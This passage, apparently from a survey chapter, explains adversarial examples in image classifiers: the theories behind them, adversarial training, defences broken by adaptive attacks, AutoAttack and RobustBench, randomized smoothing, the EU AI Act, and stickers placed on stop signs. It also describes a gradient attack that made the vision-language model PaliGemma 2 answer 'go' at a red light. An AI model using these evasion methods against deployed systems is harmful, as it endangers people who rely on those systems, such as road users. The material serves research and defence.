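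However, a deep network is linear only in patches. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from a picture to its altered version and found that it crossed many of these patches. Lines in the direction of the fast gradient sign method crossed more patches than lines in random directions, the opposite of what one would expect from the linear account. Attacks that take many steps also work better than those that take one, which suggests that the curves and corners matter.

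A bigger picture gives the attacker more values to change, but the score of an unaltered picture usually grows with the number of values too, so size alone does not determine how vulnerable a classifier is. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), proposed that the decision boundary tilts along directions in which real pictures hardly vary, which brings it close to those pictures. Suppose the top-left pixel is black in every training picture. Its weight then never affects a training score, so fitting those pictures does not correct it, and an attacker can change the score by brightening that pixel.

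### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave an account in which the network has made no mistake about the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, and give the two possible labels the values y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

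average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that helps predict the label, robust or not. Pointed ears are probably a robust feature of cats. A faint texture that no person would notice might also predict the label well, but an attacker could reverse it with a tiny change. Different networks trained on similar pictures would learn many of the same faint patterns, which would also explain why attacks transfer between them.

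To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a different label at random, and altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label. They then stored the picture under the new label. A dog with an invisible change was stored as "cat", for example, so to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on this collection reached good accuracy on unaltered pictures with their true labels. The visible dog could not have taught the network to recognise cats, so the faint changes must have carried real information about them. The result also held when they assigned the wrong labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong category.

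In another experiment they tried to remove the faint patterns from the training pictures. They started with an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. The new pictures mostly contained features that the adversarially trained network used. A fresh network trained on them in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures, the fresh network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

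These experiments show that useful patterns of this kind exist and that networks learn them, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, had constructed some that don't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. The line between human and non-human patterns may also be less sharp than the theory implies. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some of the faint patterns are linked to the visible features that people use, so they look meaningless only when someone views the change by itself. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns in their judgements if they could see them. If so, a network that relies on them is sensitive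 to real evidence that people miss, though an attacker can still forge that evidence.

### Errors close to almost every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, replaced photographs with a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Their inputs were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to identify which sphere a point was on, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet when they moved points along the inner sphere in the direction of the gradient, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

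They also proved that such errors have to be close by, whatever the classifier. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy, the distance is about 0.10. If the classifier errs only once in a million points, the distance only doubles, to about 0.21.

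This happens because a sphere in many dimensions has nearly all its surface close to any equator. Suppose the errors sit together in a cap around the north pole, which keeps them as far as possible from everything else. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down only to about 78 degrees north. In 500 dimensions, the same 1% cap reaches to within about 6 degrees of the equator, where most of the other points are.

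This explains how a classifier can be almost perfect on average and still have an error next to almost every input. It is uncertain whether photographs behave the same way, because they do not spread evenly over a sphere. The theorem still allows a classifier with no errors at all, and a simpler network with a suitable structure did learn to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training points. With only a million training points, it again passed a test on 20 million new ones, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 directions.

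### How many pictures would a network call a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also blame high dimensions, but they look at the network's categories instead of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category c as the set of all possible pictures to which the network gives that label with high confidence:

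all x with every value between 0 and 1 for which P(c | x) > 0.9

For "cat", the set contains every picture that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% probability. This includes clear photographs of cats, but also pictures that look like static to a person.

Nobody can list all these pictures, so Salvatore and colleagues collected samples. Each sample started with every pixel value drawn at random. The program computed how to raise the probability of "cat", shifted the picture that way, and reset any value that left the range from 0 to 1. It repeated these steps until the probability passed 0.9. The researchers then estimated in two ways how many dimensions the samples occupy.

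The participation ratio measures in how many directions the samples vary substantially. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions (the principal axes of the data), it equals

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 10. The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The more dimensions there are, the closer these two distances tend to be. This method needs an enormous number of samples when the dimension is high, so for networks it gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

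| Pictures (32 by 32 pixels, 3,072 values) | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 category | about 10 | about 20 |
| Pictures an ordinary network confidently puts in one category | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Pictures that CLIP matches strongly to "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Same as the second row, for the most robust networks tested | about 250 | about 150 |

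The paper's main illustration compares 3,060 dimensions with about 20, but these figures come from different measures. The gap is still very large on either measure alone. It also appears in CLIP (third row), a network that learned to match pictures with captions instead of sorting them into fixed categories, so the gap does not depend on ordinary training with labels. With larger pictures of 150,528 values, CLIP's sets had a participation ratio above 135,000, and a string of random letters produced a set about as large as a real caption did.

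If a set of pictures extends in nearly every direction, few pictures are far from it. Salvatore and colleagues calculate this for a simplified case, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions placed at random among pictures with D values. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as the ellipsoid gains dimensions, and another term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For pictures with 3,072 values, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. A dog picture would then be close to pictures that the classifier labels "cat", "truck" and "ostrich", and an attacker would only have to find one of them.

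They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. If the account is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds that have fewer dimensions and lie farther from random pictures. Both trends appeared clearly, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce these dimensions. Samples from most of the manifolds looked like noise. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and those manifolds had participation ratios of only 140, 133 and 80.

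The measurements support a strong association between high dimension and vulnerability, but it remains a hypothesis that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training requires a network to label every slightly altered picture of a dog correctly, which removes those pictures from the "cat" set. The sets may therefore be smaller because the network is robust. Testing whether dimension is the cause would require reducing the dimensions directly and checking whether robust accuracy rises.

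The comparison with people also has a weakness. The figure of about 20 describes the photographs in a data set, but under the definition used for networks, the human set for "cat" would include every picture that people would confidently call a cat, such as photographs with faint grain added in any of the 3,072 directions. The nearest-neighbour dimension of that set would surely be much higher than 20. The noise samples are better evidence of a difference between networks and people, because no person would call them cats.

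### How people label the same pictures

If networks became robust by learning to recognise objects as people do, robust networks and people should agree about unfamiliar pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched the settings of a realistic image generator to find pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for such pictures and rated how sure they were. Each of the 1,008 pictures received ten judgements.

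The classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and every human choice agreed with exactly one of them, but no classifier did noticeably better than the others. A classifier that shared people's categories would have matched people's choices in most of its disagreements with other classifiers, and in a simulation of that case it did so more than 85% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time, so the pictures were not simply too vague to label. Even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the classifiers stayed near 50%.

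This is a harsh test, because the search looked for each classifier's own weaknesses and nobody can run the same search on a person. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. This seems to conflict with the recognisable horse and dog that Salvatore and colleagues obtained from their most robust networks, but all 17 networks were already among the most robust available, so their robust accuracy may have varied too little to show a trend.

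Despite the mismatch, robustness may still be a useful step towards human-like vision. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work with simpler pictures, in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training only constrains a network's answers in a small region around each training photograph, and these pictures lay outside those regions.

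Small changes to a picture can affect people too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* mentions evidence that human perception may be open to some adversarial attacks, and Reznik and colleagues cite later experiments in which pictures optimised against robust networks also influenced people. Subtle changes make people only slightly more likely to choose the attacker's label, whereas an ordinary network may switch to the wrong label with near certainty. Human vision could have weaknesses that remain hidden because nobody can compute a person's gradient.

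### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many newer systems have no fixed list of categories. A vision-language model, for example, takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies projected gradient descent to the openly available model PaliGemma 2. Given a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model correctly answered "stop". The attack then altered the picture to raise the model's score for "go" and lower its score for "stop". After four steps "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. By the eighth step "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty steps by 13.7 to 5.6.

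The attack carries over because the model chooses its next word by comparing scores, much as a classifier chooses a category. Each word or word fragment in its vocabulary acts as a category, which gives an attacker more options. The engineers also made the model answer "eject", a reply that the designer of a driving system might never have planned for.

NVIDIA demonstrated the attack on one picture, with full access to the model, and gives no success rate over many pictures. The result is therefore weak evidence about the strongest commercial models, whose weights are secret. An attacker would have to query those models repeatedly or develop the attack on an open model and rely on it transferring. Attackers also rarely control every pixel that a camera or screen supplies. When the engineers confined the changes to a patch in one part of the picture, the attack worked only if the patch was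 in exactly the right position, and changes in lighting or camera noise could also make it fail.

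## Defences tested on image benchmarks

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against small computed changes to pictures, and compare them on standard collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An agreed perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel value, usually to 8 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for the larger pictures in ImageNet. The robust accuracies below use these budgets unless stated otherwise. Many defences that did well in their first tests failed as soon as somebody designed an attack for them.

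### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training has held up better than any other practical defence. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss J small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed each picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

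The attacker solves the inner problem and the defender solves the outer one. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent, the many-step attack from the previous section. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a typical procedure. They attacked each batch of pictures with ten steps of 2 levels each, computed the loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels, and adjusted the weights to lower it. Each batch needs new attacks because changes computed against the old weights may not fool the new ones.

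For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer, which shows what the training does to the weights. Let the label y be +1 for a truck and −1 for anything else. The classifier is right when y · (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b) is positive, and the attacker's best move lowers this number by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A pixel value therefore helps only if it contributes more, on average, than the attacker can take away. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture is 0.01 above the overall average for trucks and 0.01 below it for other things, with independent random variation of about 0.1. The sum of the values separates the two groups almost perfectly, because it averages 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7 above the overall average for trucks and 30.7 below it for other things, with random variation of only about 5.5. An attacker who can move every value by 0.031 shifts the sum by about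 95 and reverses nearly every answer.

Adversarial training pushes such weights towards zero. If the only other evidence is a visible shape that identifies trucks 95% of the time, the classifier's accuracy falls from almost 100% to 95%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made a fuller version of this argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019).

Papers on robust networks rarely report how well the same network does without adversarial training, so the loss of ordinary accuracy is easy to overlook. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated this loss for 186 robust networks. On average, their accuracy on untouched pictures was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the average gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 points for the ten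 networks with an exact match. These gaps are approximate, because Bunzel took many of the comparison figures from older papers. The robust ImageNet networks from 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on untouched pictures, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%.

Whether a robust network is the better choice depends partly on how common attacks are. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network typically labels about 95% of untouched pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. Bunzel's 98 robust networks average 87.5% on untouched pictures and 53.4% on attacked ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the robust network does better only when attackers alter more than about 12% of the pictures. An operator who expects one attack in 10,000 pictures would benefit from the robust network only if errors on attacked pictures did far more harm than errors on untouched ones.

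Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that one training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. A shortcut called "free" adversarial training reuses each gradient calculation to update both the picture and the weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, on a small CIFAR-10 network, the shortcut reached 40.2% robust accuracy and the full ten-step method reached 47.0%. When the budget doubled to 16 levels, the shortcut gave 0% in every run and the full method gave 22.3%. A network trained on weak attacks can learn to make those attacks fail without becoming robust to stronger ones.

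### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences worked in the same misleading way. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it makes no progress. Pictures that fool the network still exist, but the attacker needs another way to find them.

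An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it. The attack program applies the rounding when it computes the network's answer, but ignores it when computing the gradient. Because the rounded picture is close to the original, this gradient still points in a useful direction. If the defence changes the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. These attacks are called adaptive because the attacker designs them for a particular defence.

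In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that were claimed to resist white-box attackers and had been accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training.

Some of the defeated defences cleaned the picture before classifying it. One method cropped and compressed pictures or rebuilt them from pieces of unaltered ones, and its accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures fell to 0%. Another, PixelDefend, changed each picture slightly to make it more probable under a model of natural pictures, and its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures fell to 9%. Newer cleaning methods add noise to the picture, then remove it with a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures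 from noise. In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported about 71% accuracy for such a method on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. A year later, Lee and Kim attacked it with gradients computed through the cleaning step and averaged over many random draws, and measured about 47%.

Attack detectors try to recognise altered pictures so that the system can abstain. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and evaded all of them. An attacker can add the detector's score to the loss and search for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector. Detectors also flag some unaltered pictures, and these false alarms would outnumber the true ones wherever attacks are rare.

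By 2020 most researchers knew to test their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to do this, and defeated them all. They chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would fail. It does show that inventors can miss attacks that break their own defences. Someone who wants a defence to succeed may stop trying to break it sooner than an attacker would.

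### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time, and two experts may get different results. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to adjust. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. One raises the ordinary loss. The other uses a different loss, because a network can disable the ordinary one by accident. If a network multiplies all its scores by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but its probabilities become so extreme that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The second loss is

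−(score of the correct category − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

and multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. The third attack searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth changes random squares of the picture and keeps those that help, so it works without any gradient. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on more than 50 published networks. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points.

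RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up in 2020, ranks networks by these tests. It lists four published CIFAR-10 defences from 2019 and 2020 with a robust accuracy between 0% and 1.4%, although they label 89% to 94% of unaltered pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017 still scores 44.0%. It scored 45.8% against their own strongest attack in the previous section's tests, so several years of better attacks have lowered its score by less than two percentage points.

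AutoAttack can also miss errors. In the "k-winners-take-all" defence, each layer of the network passes on only its largest values, which makes the loss jump up and down when the picture changes slightly. AutoAttack left one such network with 18.5% robust accuracy, and repeating two of its component attacks more times lowered that to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced another such network's robust accuracy to 0.16%.

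RobustBench therefore also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. The table compares some defences added to networks that were already robust. MeanSparse replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with that average. The other defence adds a block that solves a differential equation.

| Added defence | Original network, AutoAttack | With the defence, AutoAttack | With the defence, best known attack |
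|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (best network) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (another network) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each defence seemed to improve the network under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack more than cancelled the gain. For MeanSparse, the attacker replaced the blocked part of the gradient with an approximation, as in the rounding example. For the other defence, the attacker computed changes against the original network, and these also fooled the defended one. Leaderboard gains of a point or two are therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless someone has also run an adaptive attack.

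RobustBench aims to exclude defences that merely block gradients, because AutoAttack would overestimate their robustness. It makes an exception for networks whose robustness can be proved.

Software agents may eventually do much of the adaptive testing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had agents based on large language models try to break published defences without human help. Their best-designed agent broke 75% of defences written as homework exercises but only 13% of real ones, while a stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. Those figures date from March 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming and research.

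### Why a measured score is only an upper bound

Testers can't try every allowed change to a picture, so they estimate robust accuracy by counting the pictures on which their attacks failed. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this count can be too high but not too low, because a stronger attack might succeed where the earlier ones did not.

Two attacks on the same network can give different robust accuracies. One of the ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues compared with people had a robust accuracy of 46.5% under a 100-step attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack on the same 1,000 pictures. For their most robust classifier, the figures were 63.9% and 62.3%.

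Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tried to find out how much AutoAttack itself misses. Their attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network, instead of any change within a fixed budget. If d(x) is the smallest such change that any attack has found for picture x, then for every budget ε

estimated robust accuracy = the share of pictures with d(x) > ε

This gives a whole curve from one set of attacks. Adding attacks can never increase d(x), so it can never raise the curve. The researchers tested seven attack methods on 17 networks to find which combination produced the smallest changes for a given amount of computing. They compared that combination with AutoAttack on 13 other networks.

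The result depends on how one measures the size of a change. The budgets so far have limited the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean or ℓ2 size is instead the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a few large changes or many small ones. On this measure, the new combination found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 networks. With the most computing, it lowered their robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and that of one ImageNet network from 20.3% to 15.5%. On the largest-change measure, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and AutoAttack did better by an average of 0.2 points.

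The usual leaderboard figures are therefore probably close to the best that current attacks can do. It is less certain how close they are to the defences' true robustness, since all seven methods follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues note that their tests would not fairly assess a defence that hides its gradient.

They also found that robustness to one type of change was a poor guide to robustness to another. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to withstand small changes to every pixel value, had 66.7% robust accuracy against such changes. This fell to 7.8% when the attacker could instead make changes adding up to 12, enough to move twelve of the image's 3,072 values from minimum to maximum. A network trained against the second type of change had 51.7% robust accuracy against it, but only 35.7% against the first. Rankings also depended on how much change the attacker was allowed, and all ten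 ImageNet networks moved by at least two places when the researchers varied this limit.

### The best results so far

| Test and budget | Best robust accuracy | Accuracy of the same network on untouched pictures | Date of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 73.7% | 93.7% | 2024, still first on RobustBench in April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 42.7% | 75.2% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels, RobustBench networks | 62.1% | 78.8% | 2024, still first in July 2026 |
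| ImageNet, 4 levels, any network | 71.0% | 83.9% | 2024 |

The CIFAR-100 figure also comes from RobustBench. The third row shows the AutoAttack score that Bunzel lists for a MeanSparse network, so a targeted attack might lower the figure by a few points, as happened with the MeanSparse networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The highest ImageNet figure is from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce the computing needed, they did most of the training on smaller pictures with attacks of only one or two steps, then finished with a short phase of full-size pictures and three-step attacks. The training took about 12 times as much computing as the previous record of 59.6% had needed. Without the shortcuts it would have taken about 250 times as much.

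Accuracy on untouched pictures also rose as the researchers enlarged the network and the data, and they saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. The network also resisted changes measured by Euclidean distance (70.4% accuracy), although they had not trained it on such changes. So more data reduces the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy, at least over the range they tested.

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, asked how far this approach could go on CIFAR-10. That collection has only 50,000 training pictures, so they generated up to 300 million more with diffusion models. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results:

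loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and it is lower when the generated pictures look more like real ones.

The formula showed that earlier teams had made their networks too large for the amount of data they used. A network with 79 million weights, trained for longer with the same amount of computation, beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about one point. With more computation, the team reached the 73.7% in the table. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and the team estimated that 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time would need 3,000 years to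 do them. The team's best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations.

### When the attack changes what people see

To find out why accuracy might level off at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, labelled the altered versions and rated their confidence. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the picture look like another object. People could not recognise anything in the rest with any certainty.

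These 727 pictures are not adversarial examples by the usual definition, because people would not give them the original label either. The budget of 8 levels is supposed to be too small to matter to a person, but these pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and a well-chosen change can make a blurry horse look like something else. The network's robustness probably matters too, because a robust network makes little use of the faint patterns that mislead ordinary ones. An attack on it therefore has to change the visible shapes, which also affects how people label the picture.

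If people could correctly label every altered picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test would be 90.5%, close to the limit of about 90% that the formula predicts. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Both estimates are rough because the judges were three of the researchers, and they mislabelled some of the unaltered versions, so some pictures were hard before the attack. The match with the predicted limit could also be partly luck, since the prediction comes from extending a curve far beyond the data.

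Even so, a network that agreed perfectly with people would score about 90% on the benchmark, and a network that scored higher would be giving labels that people reject. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid pictures, or designing attacks that have to keep the object recognisable. Both require expensive human judgement, and the invalid pictures would differ between networks because every network needs its own attack.

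Progress on the leaderboard has been slow since then. Bunzel found in July 2026 that its newest entry dated from 2024. The cost estimate is probably one reason, and many researchers have moved on to attacks on language models.

### A guarantee from random noise

Attacks can prove that a network is vulnerable, but proving that it is safe requires certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the network's answer. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy must lie between these figures. However, the network classifies only 44.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, and such proofs are hard to carry out for large networks.

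*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a robustness guarantee that works for a network of any size. The method can use any classifier as its base classifier. To label a picture x, it makes many copies of x, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. The probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, A, is p_A, and the probability that it gets the next most common label, B, is p_B.

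If an attacker shifts the picture by δ, a change of Euclidean size r, the noisy copies shift with it and the probabilities of A and B change. Nobody knows exactly which noisy pictures the base classifier labels A, so we have to work out how much these probabilities could change in the worst case.

Only the noise along the direction of δ matters, and in that direction it follows an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve. The shift does the most damage if the noisy pictures labelled A are those that lie furthest back in that direction, because the shift moves the copies away from them. With Φ for the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, this worst-case set contains all noise below Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations. After the shift, its probability is

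Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

By the same reasoning, B gains the most if its pictures lie furthest forward, and its probability rises to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ )

A stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Take noise of σ = 0.5, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and suppose 90% of the noisy copies get the label "dog" and 10% get "cat". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28,

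R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

In the worst case, a shift of 0.25 would change the shares to 78% and 22%, and a shift of 0.5 would change them to 61% and 39%. At 0.64 the two labels would tie. No smaller change can alter the answer, whether or not the attacker uses gradients or knows everything about the network.

In practice, p_A can only be estimated, so Cohen and colleagues ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and calculated a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If the top label's lead is too small, the system abstains. On ImageNet, they certified the correct label for 49% of the pictures at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. More noise allows larger radii but hides the object, so accuracy on untouched pictures falls.

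These radii are smaller than they may seem. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture is just under 3 levels per value, compared with the usual budget of 8. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, it is less than half a level. The radius would have to be about 6.1 to cover every change of up to 4 levels per value on ImageNet.

The guarantee also covers only changes within a certain Euclidean distance of the original picture. Turning a picture by ten degrees or sticking a patch on it can change it by far more than that, so the certificate doesn't protect against either. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that the answer is correct. The 99.9% confidence allows about one false certificate in every thousand pictures. Running a network 100,000 times per picture is also too slow for a car that has to read a sign in a fraction of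 a second. A system can label pictures with far fewer noisy copies, but it then can't certify radii as large.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The Act's high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, border control and road traffic safety. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. These attacks include poisoning training data and using "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

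Article 15 leaves any minimum robust accuracy, perturbation budget or test to technical standards and to what suits the circumstances. This flexibility is sensible, because a law that required, say, 70% accuracy under AutoAttack would favour networks that resist changes few real attackers make. However, a provider could meet the wording with a defence that nobody has attacked adaptively, unless the standards or the assessors require such a test.

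The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

If NIST's assessment still holds, providers will have no complete solution to adopt by then. In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues identify three defences against evasion that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proof about a network's behaviour). All three reduce accuracy and need more computation, and formal verification is also hard to apply to large networks. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate is still an open problem.

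## Altered road signs and the cars that read them

The attacks on image benchmarks assume that the attacker can set every pixel value in the image a classifier receives. Someone who wants to mislead a car can only alter a sign or put up something the car will mistake for one, and can't control the distance, angle or lighting when the car's camera photographs it. Researchers call an object altered for this purpose a physical adversarial example.

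### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known experiment is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017; conference version 2018). They built two classifiers for cropped pictures of road signs. They trained one on 17 common American signs, and it labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. They trained the other on German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and it labelled 95.7% correctly. The team knew everything about both classifiers and tried to make them read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

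A change computed to fool a classifier on one image file seldom works on a real sign. As a car approaches, the sign grows and turns in the camera's view and the light changes, so a pattern that works only from ten feet away works in few of the pictures. The camera's sensor may not pick up a very faint pattern, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. The attacker also can't change the background, which digital attacks alter along with the sign.

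Eykholt and colleagues therefore looked for a single pattern that fooled the classifier on average over many photographs of the sign. The photographs were taken from different positions and in different light, and software added further variation. They changed only the surface of the sign. Some patterns covered the whole sign as a poster, and others were black and white stickers that resembled graffiti, which most drivers ignore.

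The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some of the signs with a phone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the sign as the speed limit they had chosen.

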